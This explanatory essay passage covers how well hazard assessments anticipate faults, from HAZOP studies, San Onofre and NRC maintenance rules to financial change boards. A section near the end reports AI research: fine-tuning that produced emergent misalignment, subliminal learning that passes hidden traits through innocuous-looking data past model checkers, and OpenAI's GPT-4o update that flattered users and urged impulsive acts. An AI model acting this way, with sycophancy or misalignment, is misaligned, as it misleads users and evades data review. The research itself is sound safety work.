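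The team started with about 200 significant sources of hazard. Checks around start-up revealed about 20 more that nobody could have found on the diagrams, so Taylor and colleagues estimate that the analyses on paper were about 90% complete. They wrote this straight after start-up and assumed that no hazards were left to find. If another 20 had still been hidden, the figure would have been 83%. They also left repair and maintenance out of the analysis, although several of the accidents described earlier happened during such work.

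Some of the problems found at start-up involved details that don't normally appear on drawings. For instance, the drain taps on the heating jacket pointed at the insulation of a nearby pipe, so anyone who opened one would have been splashed with hot water. The team had foreseen other problems but misjudged their size. They knew the product could freeze and block the condenser, where vapour is cooled back to liquid, but they thought the cooling water would be warm enough to prevent it. The water was sometimes colder than that, and blockages were more frequent than they had assumed. Taylor and colleagues conclude that analysts can often tell from a plant's layout that a disturbance is possible, but find it much harder to predict its size.

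The most serious discovery was that a single fault in the electronic controller could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation vessel at any time, even when the vessel was full of boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem during the design, but they had described the necessary action ambiguously, and partial improvements made the problem seem less urgent. A company can therefore start up a plant without properly dealing with a hazard that the assessor found. Taylor and colleagues recommend analysing the design again after each solution.

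The results also depended on the forms the team used. When the team analysed similar vessels in an earlier design, it recorded 9 possible disturbances. For the final design, it used forms with a printed list of common causes and recorded 19. The team had more experience by then, so the forms may not explain the whole difference, but it found the list especially helpful late in the day, when people were running out of ideas.

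### Comparing assessments with accidents

For his 1985 thesis, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, the Finnish researcher Jouko Suokas had separate analysts study the same workplace, compared their results with those of other methods, and checked both against real accidents. Suokas (1988) points out in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics often called such analyses incomplete, but hardly anyone had evaluated them scientifically.

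*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports some of Suokas's figures. Among the hazards HAZOP was designed to find, it found 89% of those revealed by any method in the experiment. When he used accident reports as the standard instead, the figure was 71%. Agreement between separate analysts was as low as 50% when he counted hazards together with the events and standing conditions that could lead to an accident. Suokas partly blames the way analysts search, which depends more on their experience and ideas than on a procedure that would give everyone the same answer.

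For *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the factors behind each incident HAZOP, action error analysis and two other methods would have identified if applied to the whole plant.

| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
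|---|---|
| Equipment and other physical parts | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

The hardest factors to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of what was happening in the process. The Anacortes fire is an example of a wrong diagnosis, since the people there believed the drum had cooled. Design errors may be hard for a HAZOP to find because the team compares each part with its intended purpose, and has nothing to compare that purpose with if the purpose itself is wrong.

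These shares are judgements, made after the incidents, about what analysts would have found. Hindsight may have made them too high. Sampling only incidents would make them too low, because it leaves out hazards that plants had already dealt with. The differences between the rows are probably more reliable than the overall figure.

Later work has not removed the basic problem. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment. They say that HAZOP doesn't guarantee completeness and that attempts to partly automate it haven't been fully satisfactory.

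### What two separate lists reveal

A company with no accidents to learn from can still estimate how much its assessors have missed by asking two teams to do the same assessment. The UK Ministry of Defence could do this when two contractors competed to supply the same equipment for a vehicle. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and spent similar amounts of time on the assessment.

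Caseley and colleagues describe how independent safety auditors compared the lists. By the end, one contractor had 40 hazards and the other had 41, with 35 in common, so together they had found 46. To estimate the total, the researchers borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Biologists catch some animals, tag them and let them go. If half of the next catch has tags, the first catch was probably about half the population. With hazards, the calculation is:

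estimated total = first list × second list ÷ hazards on both = 40 × 41 ÷ 35 ≈ 47

By this estimate, the contractors together had missed only one hazard. Halfway through the work, one had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, with 22 on both lists. Together they had found 56 different hazards, out of an estimated total of about 68.

The method assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. Here, both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. If two teams each find the same 50 easy hazards and neither can find another 20, the formula gives a total of 50 when there are actually 70. As in the model of combined detection, a second team adds most when it misses different hazards from the first.

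The contractors also disagreed about how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, their ratings were three levels apart, which is the difference between negligible and catastrophic. Part of the disagreement came from real differences in the designs, since one used more toxic materials. Such disagreements still matter if a company uses severity to decide which changes need a full assessment, because a hazard rated low may not get one.

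### Which parts of a program will change

Software developers' predictions are easier to check. In *Impact Analysis*, Jönsson and Lindvall define the term as identifying what has to be modified to make a change, or how the change would affect the system. Before a release, engineers can list the parts they expect to change, and researchers can later compare that list with the parts the engineers changed.

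Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How well do experienced software developers predict software change*, compared predicted changes with actual ones at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. The program had 136 classes, which are units of code that group data with the operations on it. The engineers predicted that they would have to change 30 of them and said they were sure the number was right. They changed all 30, but also 64 others, so they had predicted only about a third of the 94 classes affected.

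Most of the 64 unexpected changes may have been harmless. The study measured how well engineers predict the extent of a change, which is only one part of predicting its risk. That part is important because testers often use the list of predicted classes to decide where to look. If they had planned their tests around the 30 classes and never updated the plan, they would have ignored twice as many altered classes as they examined. Unlike the crew at Anacortes, developers can correct their plan before release, because they have an exact record of what they altered once they have written the code.

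Experience may help less than one would expect. Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company. The most experienced didn't predict maintenance problems any better than those with little or medium experience, and a simple model with one variable did better. People who knew a particular application well did run into major unexpected problems less often. Experience seems to have made them better at the work without making them better at predicting where it would go wrong.

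### The steam generators at San Onofre

A detailed calculation can also be wrong, and the whole assessment may depend on it. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison restarted the two reactors at its San Onofre plant with new steam generators built by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Inside each generator, hot water from the reactor flowed through 9,727 thin, U-shaped tubes and boiled the water around them. The tubes also kept the radioactive water separate from the steam that drove the turbine.

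On 31 January 2012, a tube in unit 3 began to leak after about 11 months of operation, and operators shut the reactor down. Inspectors found that more than 300 tubes had rubbed against their neighbours, and eight tubes later failed pressure tests. Unit 2, which was already shut down for refuelling, had much less of this kind of wear.

The cause was a form of vibration called fluid-elastic instability. Fluid flowing past a tube makes it vibrate slightly, and friction and the surrounding liquid normally absorb the energy. Above a critical speed, the tube gains energy from the flow faster than it loses it, so the vibration grows until the tube hits something. Designers divide the expected flow speed by the critical speed, and the result has to be below 1.

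Mitsubishi's engineers had assessed vibration before they built the generators. But in 2012 the NRC's inspectors found that Mitsubishi's computer program had underestimated the speed of the steam and water by a factor of three to four. Suppose an engineer calculates that the flow is at 0.4 times the speed at which a tube becomes unstable, which looks safe. If the true speed is three times the calculated speed, the ratio is 1.2 and the tube is unstable. The program also underestimated how dry the steam was, and drier steam damps vibration less.

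Mitsubishi had also designed the supports mainly to stop the tubes from moving out of the plane of the U. At San Onofre the tubes moved within that plane, a kind of instability that the industry hadn't seen in working steam generators of this type. Someone checking the design against past experience would have had little reason to look for it. A bench test wouldn't have helped much either, because testers would have had to reproduce the boiling flow around thousands of tubes at full power. The fault appeared only in operation, first as a small leak. The operators stopped the reactor before a tube burst, but neither reactor ran again. Edison announced in June 2013 that it would close the plant.

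Edison had assessed the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59 and decided that the new design didn't need the NRC's prior approval. In October 2014, the NRC's inspector general reported that the agency's own inspectors had reviewed the decision in 2009 and missed weaknesses in the screening and evaluation. As a result, there was no assurance that Edison had been right to go ahead without a licence amendment for the design.

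Asking for approval might not have saved the generators. An NRC reviewer who accepted the calculated flow speeds would probably have accepted the design. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to repeat the calculation with a different program, as the NRC did after the leak, when it got much higher speeds. A second, independent calculation could therefore have given a warning before anyone installed the generators, but a careful reader of the first calculation would not have spotted the fault.

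The screening rule may even have discouraged a better design. Mitsubishi's later analysis of the causes records that its designers had noticed the steam would be drier than in earlier models. They considered several changes to reduce the problem and rejected them all. One difficulty was that the changes might have made the generators harder to justify under 50.59. If people expect a design to pass a screen, they may choose one that does, even when another would be safer.

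### Training data that looks harmless

AI developers have a particular reason to want good predictions, because they can read the data before they train a model on it. In 2025, researchers found two effects that someone reading the data could easily miss.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, each with an example answer that contained a security weakness and didn't tell the user about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some answers contained the claim that AI should enslave humans, and others contained harmful advice. This happened in about 20% of the model's answers to a chosen set of questions, and less often on a broader set. The original model gave no such answers to the chosen questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because training on a narrow task had changed the model's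 behaviour much more widely.

Someone who inspected the data would have noticed the insecure code and might have predicted that the model would write more of it. The wider effect was much harder to foresee. Experts surveyed by the researchers before publication found the results highly unexpected.

The effect also depended on context. When the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class, training on the same code didn't make the model misaligned. Counting weaknesses in the two datasets would therefore not have shown which one caused the problem. Other researchers soon produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. An assessor who knows about these results can predict that training on subtly harmful answers may have wide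 effects, but almost nobody would have predicted this at the start of 2025.

The other effect, subliminal learning, is harder to guard against by reading the data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't in the right format, and trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also had a misaligned model generate numbers, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The copy trained on these lists gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time. When the researchers had other models look for signs of the trait in the data, the models didn't reliably find any.

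The explanation lies in the weights that both models started with. Suppose the first model, called the teacher, has weights that differ from the starting weights by a small amount Δ. Its output for a given input then differs from the starting model's output by about g · Δ, where g records how sensitive the output is to each weight. The second model, the student, begins at the starting weights. Developers train it to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, in steps of size η. The first step changes its weights by 2η(g · Δ)g. To find out whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the change by Δ:

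2η(g · Δ)g · Δ = 2η(g · Δ)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, whatever the input is about. Training on numbers can therefore pass on a liking for owls. The result holds for small steps and small differences, and only if both models start from the same weights. Otherwise, the student's outputs have different sensitivities and the argument fails. In the experiments, the trait usually didn't pass between models with different origins.

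Assessors can't see the trait in the numbers, but they can find out which model produced them. If someone has reason to distrust that model, and it is related to the one they intend to train, they can refuse the data even if they find nothing wrong with its content. This only works if the company has kept records of where its data came from.

### Tools that predict

Researchers have also developed tools that can detect things a human reader can't. Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described one of them, persona vectors, in August 2025. They start with a trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with whatever they say. They have a model answer the same questions under instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it, and average its internal activity for each set of instructions. The persona vector is the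 difference between the two averages, which is a direction in that activity.

To assess a set of training data, they run it through the model before any training takes place. For each question, they compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given by itself, and measure how far apart the two lie along the vector *v*:

predicted shift = average of (activity for the answer in the data − activity for the model's own answer) · *v*

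A large positive result suggests that training on the data will strengthen the trait. The researchers tested this for sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to make up facts, on two models with about 7 and 8 billion weights. When they trained the models, the shift in activity along the vector had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match. The forecast made from the data alone also predicted well which datasets would cause trouble. In a large collection of real conversations, it picked out examples that raised the level of a trait but that another model had checked and not flagged.

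But someone has to choose which traits to measure, so the method is better suited to detecting hazards people already know about than to discovering new ones. A developer who measured sycophancy and made-up facts would not have detected a preference for owls, and before 2025 few people would have thought to check whether a set of programming exercises could make a model evil. The two models tested were also much smaller than those that leading companies sell.

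Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes predictions about ordinary code. Its engineers trained models on past changes to its software, some of which had caused serious incidents for users. Each new change gets a score for how likely it is to cause one, and the company can hold back those with the highest scores for more checks. In a paper from 2024, the engineers reported how many incidents different models would have caught:

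| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught by a simple statistical model | Incidents caught by the best language models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

If Meta had held back 5%, 10% or 50% of changes at random, it would have caught about the same percentage of incidents. The risk scores do better than that, especially at the top of the ranking, where the language models catch about five times as many incidents as chance would. Even so, about three-quarters of the incidents come from changes outside the 5% scored as riskiest. To catch nearly nine in ten, Meta would have to hold back half of all changes.

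Meta has used the scores mainly to let more changes through. Companies often forbid all changes to their software during important events, but Meta now allows changes with low risk scores. It says its engineers released more than 10,000 changes during one such event in 2024 with minimal effect on users. For this purpose the scores don't have to be very accurate, as long as they are better than treating every change as equally dangerous.

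The scores depend on new changes resembling past ones. For example, a model trained on CrowdStrike's earlier rule files might well have given the faulty one a low score. Statistical models and experienced engineers both have difficulty assessing a change with a new kind of fault, because both rely on past changes.

### Which hazards people can foresee

People can foresee a hazard fairly well if it works in a familiar way and the documents show the parts involved. For example, an assessor can easily see that closing a valve cuts a vessel off from its relief valve. When assessors miss such a hazard, a different method or a second team will often find it, as action error analysis did in Denmark. Meta's scores and persona vectors also work best for these hazards, because someone has already seen enough examples to know what to measure.

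It's harder to predict how big an effect will be than to recognize that it could occur. The Danish team knew that the condenser could freeze, and Mitsubishi's engineers knew that tubes could vibrate. Both considered the right question but relied on a wrong number. More discussion would probably not have helped, because everyone would have used the same number. The Danish team needed to measure the temperature of the cooling water, and Mitsubishi's engineers needed to calculate the flow differently.

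Someone who works only from drawings has almost no way to spot details that the documents leave out, such as the direction of a drain tap. They also have almost no way to spot mistakes that nobody has made yet, such as a loose wire or a valve fitted backwards.

A new failure mechanism is the hardest to foresee. Nobody assessing the San Onofre generators had a record of tubes failing that way, and nobody had reported emergent misalignment before 2025. But an assessor can often tell that a change goes beyond past experience, even without knowing what will go wrong. Mitsubishi's designers knew that the steam would be drier than in their earlier generators. That would have been a reason to inspect some tubes after a few months, and unit 3 leaked before the new tubes' first inspection in service.

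## Whether a mandatory assessment is done well, and what it costs

Even an easily foreseen hazard can be missed if nobody does the assessment, or if somebody fills in the form without thinking. Regulators can address the first problem by making assessments compulsory, but it is less clear that this helps with the second. The benefit of requiring assessments can therefore be quite different from the benefit of doing them carefully.

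Suppose a plant makes 1,000 changes a year, and ten of them contain a hazard that the tests would miss. A careful assessor catches such a hazard half the time. If staff already assess 90% of changes voluntarily, and the ten hazards are spread evenly across all the changes, they catch 4.5 of them on average. If a rule makes them assess every change, they catch five. But if the extra paperwork makes everyone less careful, and the catch rate falls to 40%, they catch only four, and the plant is better off without the rule.

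The answer changes if people tend to skip the dangerous changes. Suppose five of the ten hazards are in the 10% of changes that nobody assesses, perhaps because staff add those jobs at the last minute. Voluntary assessment catches only 2.5 hazards, so mandatory assessment does better even if assessors become less careful and catch only four of the ten.

### "Should" and "shall" at American reactors

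The 1991 maintenance rule said only that operators "should" do an assessment. After it took effect in July 1996, NRC inspectors were able to see how operators responded to that recommendation. On earlier pilot visits to nine plants, NRC staff had thought the operators' plans for assessments reasonable but couldn't evaluate them, because the operators hadn't fully put them into practice.

Joseph Callan, the NRC's executive director for operations, at first saw no need to make the assessments compulsory. In March 1997, after 18 inspections, *Maintenance Rule Status, Results, and Lessons Learned* (Callan, 1997) reported only isolated cases of weak assessments. Operators were treating the recommendation as a requirement, which Callan attributed to the obvious link between safety and equipment being out of service. But because the wording recommended assessments rather than requiring them, inspectors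 could act on a poor one only if it had caused an event or made one worse, and then only by increasing the penalty for some other violation.

Five months later he recommended changing the rule. By then the NRC had issued reports on 21 inspections, and Callan (1997), in *Potential Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3) of the Maintenance Rule*, counted only five sites where inspectors had found no weaknesses. At another five, the operator had failed to do some assessments. The other 11 had weaknesses ranging from minor gaps in training to poor methods. Most of this evidence must have come from the same inspections as the March report. The commission had asked in April for specific examples, so the staff may have read the results more critically the second time.

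At two of the five sites with missing assessments, staff seem simply to have skipped them in isolated cases. At the others, the work expanded beyond what staff had assessed. At the Perry plant in Ohio, staff had analysed a planned job that took several cooling systems and an emergency diesel generator out of service, and estimated the core damage frequency during the job at 7.7 in 100,000 per year. They then took a pump and another cooling system out of service for unplanned work, and nobody analysed the new combination. Inspectors thought the combination might have been risky enough for the plant's own procedures to require extra protection.

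At the Surry plant in Virginia, planners used a chart that showed which items they could take out of service together. It covered only 12 of the 44 items most important to safety. Since April 1996, one reactor had been running with two faulty valves in its pressure control system, but staff didn't account for them when they took other equipment out of service. In January 1997 inspectors found five combinations that nobody had analysed. The people using the chart didn't know how little it covered, so the assessment had become a formality that gave them false reassurance.

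Jobs scheduled without an assessment aren't always dangerous, though. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, inspectors found 20 jobs that planners had added to the schedule without apparent assessment, and none seemed to have put the plant in a very risky state.

At the five sites without weaknesses, risk analysts took part in planning from the start and talked regularly to the operators. These sites also had a way of dealing with unplanned work. All 21 sites were under the same rule, so its wording can't explain why these five did better.

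Callan admitted that changing "should" to "shall" wouldn't improve poor methods. An operator could use a technique that the NRC considered inferior and still comply, as long as it assessed safety before the work. He also described a broader revision that would set criteria for every method and possibly limit the risk itself. This would have dealt with the weak programmes too, but at a much greater cost to operators and the NRC. He recommended the simple change as a minimum.

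### Improvement before the rule

By April 1998 the NRC had issued reports on 50 inspections. Callan (1998), in *Proposed Revision to 10 CFR 50.65(a)(3)*, called the results a safety concern, because inspectors had found missing assessments or weaknesses at about half the sites. Subtracting the first 21 inspections gives a different impression:

| Inspection reports issued | No weaknesses found | Weaknesses, but no missed assessments | Missed assessments |
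|---|---|---|---|
| By May 1997 (21 sites) | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| From then to April 1998 (29 sites) | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Total (50 sites) | 26 | 19 | 5 |

If the staff sorted the sites the same way both times, the share without weaknesses rose from about a quarter to almost three-quarters while the assessments were still voluntary. The programme's final report, *Lessons Learned From Maintenance Rule Baseline Inspections* (Wong, Talbot and colleagues, 1999), fits this pattern. It covers 68 inspections of plants with operating licences, carried out between July 1996 and July 1998, and says the early ones revealed inadequate assessment of planned and unplanned work.

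Operators may have improved partly because they expected the assessments to become compulsory, so they might not have improved as much if nobody had proposed a requirement. The plants inspected later had good reason to expect a stricter rule. The commission told its staff to draft one in December 1997, and the Nuclear Energy Institute had itself asked for "shall" two months before that. These plants also had more time to prepare and could learn from the earlier reports.

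### The vote of June 1999

The commissioners approved the new rule by four votes to one on 18 June 1999, and their reasons are in NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999). Nils Diaz, who voted against, had supported a compulsory assessment in 1997 because of what inspectors were finding. Two days before the vote, senior staff told a meeting that no significant problems remained. Diaz concluded that "what made perfect sense in 1997 does not in 1999", and doubted that the rule would improve safety enough to justify its cost.

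Diaz also objected to the procedure. The NRC had asked the public to comment on a duty to carry out a safety assessment. Afterwards the staff added a duty to manage the risk and let operators leave less important equipment out of the assessment. Diaz thought these changes were too big to make without asking the public again, and said one of them could arguably be traced to a single comment that arrived about four months after the deadline. He would support the rule only after another round of comments.

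Most of the majority's published comments were about the guidance that would follow. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield wanted a rule that made more use of risk analysis, but feared that more debate could delay or stop the progress made so far.

The 1998 proposal contains the best reply to Diaz's point about voluntary assessments. In it, Callan pointed out that operators could drop the assessments from their programmes whenever they liked. Operators also had a commercial reason to do more work while reactors were running, since such work had already helped to cut the median refuelling shutdown from about 78 days in 1990 to 52 in 1995. Good practice in 1999 was therefore weak evidence of what operators would do ten years later, especially if a thorough assessment conflicted with the schedule.

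Chairman Shirley Jackson, who voted for the rule, raised a separate concern that if the assessment is limited to important equipment, the list of that equipment can go out of date. At the Salem and Turkey Point plants, the amount of aquatic grass in the cooling water varies with the season. When there is a lot of it, the equipment that washes the intake screens becomes very important for cooling the core. An operator who had classed that equipment as unimportant at another time of year might then wrongly leave it out of the assessment.

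### Inspections since 2000

The requirement took effect in November 2000. NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessments and Emergent Work Control* (2000), the procedure issued that month, has inspectors review about five maintenance jobs every three months at a site with one reactor, and about eight at a site with three. For each job, they check whether the operator assessed the risk, whether the assessment used complete and accurate information, and whether staff took the precautions it called for.

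The NRC later found a partial answer to the problem of bad methods. Under NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2020), the seriousness of a flawed assessment depends on how much risk the operator failed to recognise:

unrecognised risk = (correct core damage frequency − operator's estimate) × hours of work ÷ 8,760

In the earlier example of a 72-hour job, the correct frequency was 3 in 10,000 a year. If the operator had estimated 2 in 10,000, the unrecognised risk would be about 0.8 in a million, and inspectors would give the error the lowest rating, green. If the operator had done no assessment, the unrecognised risk would be the whole 2.3 in a million that the job added, and the rating would be white, one level higher. An operator can therefore be faulted for a bad assessment as well as a missing one. The formula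 doesn't work for assessments without numbers, so NRC managers judge those case by case.

NRC staff accept that failing to estimate a risk may not in itself increase it much. But they are concerned that people who don't know about the risk take no precautions and may let the dangerous state last longer than necessary. An assessment that nobody acts on would therefore do little for safety, even if its figures were correct.

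All 68 plant inspections that Wong and colleagues describe took place before the requirement, so they could only provide the "before" half of a comparison. The documents of 2000 and 2020 explain how to inspect and rate the assessments, but don't give the number found to be missing or wrong. Even with those counts, a comparison would be difficult because the inspections changed. The early inspectors reviewed each plant's whole programme, while routine inspections since 2000 sample individual jobs and only special inspections cover the programme. That change alone could reduce the number of problems found. The published figures therefore don't show whether the requirement made reactors safer.

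### Review boards at financial firms

Financial firms change their computer systems much more often than operators change reactors, so there is more data on their changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that firms made in 2019. It asked 23 banks, insurers and other firms how many changes they had made and how many had led to an incident, such as a service interruption.

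| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | More than 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | More than 33,000 | 1.5% |

These rates are approximate. The FCA gives the total number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another.

Major changes usually had to go to a change advisory board, the kind of committee that DORA criticises. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Yet major changes were more than twice as likely as others to cause an incident. The FCA questions whether the boards work as a check, and suggests that many mainly coordinate changes.

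This doesn't show that review is useless, because firms class a change as major when they think it is risky. People at the FCA's workshops said such changes were complex and hard to split into smaller ones. If 6% of major changes would have caused an incident without review, a board that prevented more than a third of those incidents would bring the rate down to 3.8%, which is still far above the rate for ordinary changes. To measure the boards' effect, the FCA would have needed to compare similar major changes with and without a review.

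The approval rate is also hard to interpret, because a board can influence a proposal before it votes. If engineers know the board will ask how they would undo a change, they have a reason to work that out in advance. Suppose teams prepare 100 proposals, 15 of them weak. Because they expect a review, they repair ten of the weak ones and withdraw four before the meeting, and the board rejects the last. The board approves 95 of the 96 proposals it sees, or 99%, even though the review process dealt with all 15 weak ones.

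A board that never read the proposals could have the same approval rate. To tell the difference, a firm could record which proposals people amended or withdrew because of the review. It could also plant a few flawed proposals, as the signalling researchers did with faults in their programs, as long as someone makes sure none of them goes ahead.

A board that sees every planned change can also help by stopping two teams from altering connected systems on the same night, just as a reactor planner can keep two emergency pumps from being out of service at the same time. The firms most consistently rated a project as risky when it depended on other projects.

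The incident rate for emergency changes is a better argument against formal review, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if firms rushed their major changes. Firms rush emergency changes through with fewer checks, yet 1.5% of them caused an incident, slightly less than the average. The FCA points out that staff often make these changes while an incident is already open, so they may not record a new one if the change goes wrong. It also suggests that people may be more alert to risk in an emergency. Many emergency changes may also be small repairs.

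Another of the FCA's findings supports formal arrangements. Firms that had kept the same system for governing changes for more than a year had proportionately fewer incidents than firms with newer systems. People may get better at using a procedure with practice. But, as in DORA's survey, a bad record may have led some firms to change their systems. With only 23 firms, the two explanations are hard to separate.

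The firms with fewer incidents also tended to manage risks continuously during a project, rather than review them only now and then, and to draw on a wide range of technical and business knowledge. This too is a correlation, but it resembles what NRC inspectors saw at the five best reactor sites, where the analysts worked with the planners throughout.

### Reviews at chemical plants

European Union countries report major chemical accidents to a shared database. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) describes a search of the database's 891 reports on incidents from 1979 to August 2017. Only four explicitly attributed the incident to a failure to manage a change. Graeme Laughland, a safety consultant at the engineering company ABB, concludes that nobody had used the management-of-change procedure in any of the four. In one case, staff had fitted a strainer in place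 of a filter, and ethylene leaked out.

Four in 891 would be less than half of 1%, a figure that Laughland himself finds hard to believe. His company tried many search terms and read more than 100 of the reports individually, and he describes the quality of the information as generally very poor. The figure mainly reflects what people wrote in the reports. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in its 2017 guidance for inspectors, attributes a vast portion of past chemical accidents to a failure to screen or analyse a proposed change. It lists several ways this can happen, from not noticing that a change adds risk to not following up on the assessors' recommendations, but gives no percentages. Neither source offers a reliable estimate of how often a proper review would have prevented an accident.

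US inspections show that a legal duty doesn't guarantee that companies have a working procedure. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, OSHA inspected American refineries from 2007 to 2011 and issued 92 citations for breaches of the management-of-change rules, about 9% of all the citations in the programme. In 39 of the 92, the refinery had failed to establish or implement the procedure, the most basic part of the duty, although the rule was at least 15 years old. Without the number of changes that the refineries made, the citations don't show how common such failures were.

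Companies also disagree about what counts as a change. The CSB concluded that badly managed mergers, reorganisations and budget cuts had greatly increased the risk of a disaster at Texas City. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) cites a 2002 survey in which only 44% of chemical companies included organisational changes in their management-of-change programmes. In 2007 the CSB asked OSHA to amend its rule to cover organisational changes explicitly. OSHA replied that the existing wording applied if such a change affected the process, and promised a memorandum to its regional offices. The CSB judged that response unacceptable. In 2018 Laughland found that companies still handled changes to staff and organisation less thoroughly than changes to equipment, and often left them to the human resources department.

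Laughland cites an accident at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, as a more recent example of inadequate management of change. In his company's audits of other sites, common faults included having no clear definition of a change, not training the people who used the procedure, and not telling them when a HAZOP was necessary. The auditors advised one plant in the Middle East to check its open cases regularly, to prevent unapproved changes and keep temporary ones from outlasting their approval.

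Some of these faults are easy to measure and correct. Laughland mentions a company that tracked its unfinished reviews and cut the number from 120 to zero by 2007. Tracking them is useful because an unfinished review may leave a safety measure undone. But staff can complete a review by signing it without reading it, so a company that wants to know whether its reviews are any good has to look at the hazards that reviewers find.

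### Delay, large batches and new labels

Inspecting the assessments takes the NRC relatively little time. In 2000 it expected its inspectors to spend 108 hours a year on them at a site with one reactor, or about five and a half hours for each job in the sample. It had also budgeted a little over three staff-years and $400,000 to develop and introduce the rule. Callan thought most operators would have little extra to do, since they already had programmes and could correct the weaknesses fairly easily. An operator with no programme would have had to spend much more.

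Delay can be a bigger cost, especially if the change is meant to make the system safer. Suppose a worn part has a 1 in 20 chance of causing an accident each year, and an assessment delays its replacement by two weeks. The wait adds this much risk:

1/20 × 2/52 ≈ 1 in 520

If assessing replacements like this one prevents an equally serious accident in 1 case out of 1,000, the delay does more harm than the assessment prevents. If the part has only a 1 in 200 chance of causing an accident each year, the risk added by the delay falls to 1 in 5,200, so it is better to wait for the assessment. A company can often avoid the choice by shutting down the equipment until the assessment is finished or by fitting a temporary safeguard. It can also assess common repairs in advance.

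DORA suspects that slow approvals also encourage people to save up changes for larger releases. If a team releases ten changes at once and something breaks, the cause could be any one of the changes or an interaction within any of the 45 pairs. If the team releases them one at a time, the tenth change adds only nine new pairs, and the team has already run the first nine together without noticing a fault.

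People can also avoid a review. According to Laughland, staff often see a thorough procedure as too bureaucratic, because they need signatures from several departments and "just want to get the job done". Paper forms get lost between offices. He worries that staff will bypass the procedure or invent shortcuts, and suggests a short form for minor changes. This sensibly reduces the burden, but it gives people a reason to describe their change as minor.

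Labels cause trouble even when nobody is trying to avoid a review. At the St. Lucie reactors in Florida, NRC inspectors found that departments defined "maintenance" differently, although whether a job needed an assessment depended on that label. At the British financial firms, emergency changes made up only 3–5% of the total, but some firms labelled almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA links emergency changes to old computer systems, so many of them may have been real emergencies. Still, the label gets a change through faster, so a firm with a slow board should check whether staff are using it for speed.

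A requirement to approve every change also becomes harder to meet properly as the number of changes grows. DORA fears that AI coding tools could create this bottleneck. Suppose a company requires a senior engineer to approve all AI-written code, and the engineer has ten hours a week for it. At 20 changes a week, each gets half an hour. At 60, each gets ten minutes, unless the company finds more reviewers or lets the changes queue. In both cases the company's records would show that the engineer approved every change, so it would also need to record how long the reviews took and what faults they found.

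## Changes to AI models and what caught their faults

AI companies can also fall behind in reviewing changes to their own models. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and the people who judged doubtful ones couldn't keep up. Several companies have published accounts of model changes that went wrong in 2025 and 2026, usually with some detail about what they had checked and how the fault was found. These accounts are a biased sample because the companies chose what to disclose, and because bad ideas rejected before training caused no incidents to report.

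### An update that users liked too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

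To train such a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

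As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall (0.74 to 0.66) if ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher (0.72 to 0.68) if they make up 40%. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards what users like could therefore pass separate tests and fail together, much as taking out pump A and generator B was dangerous only in combination.

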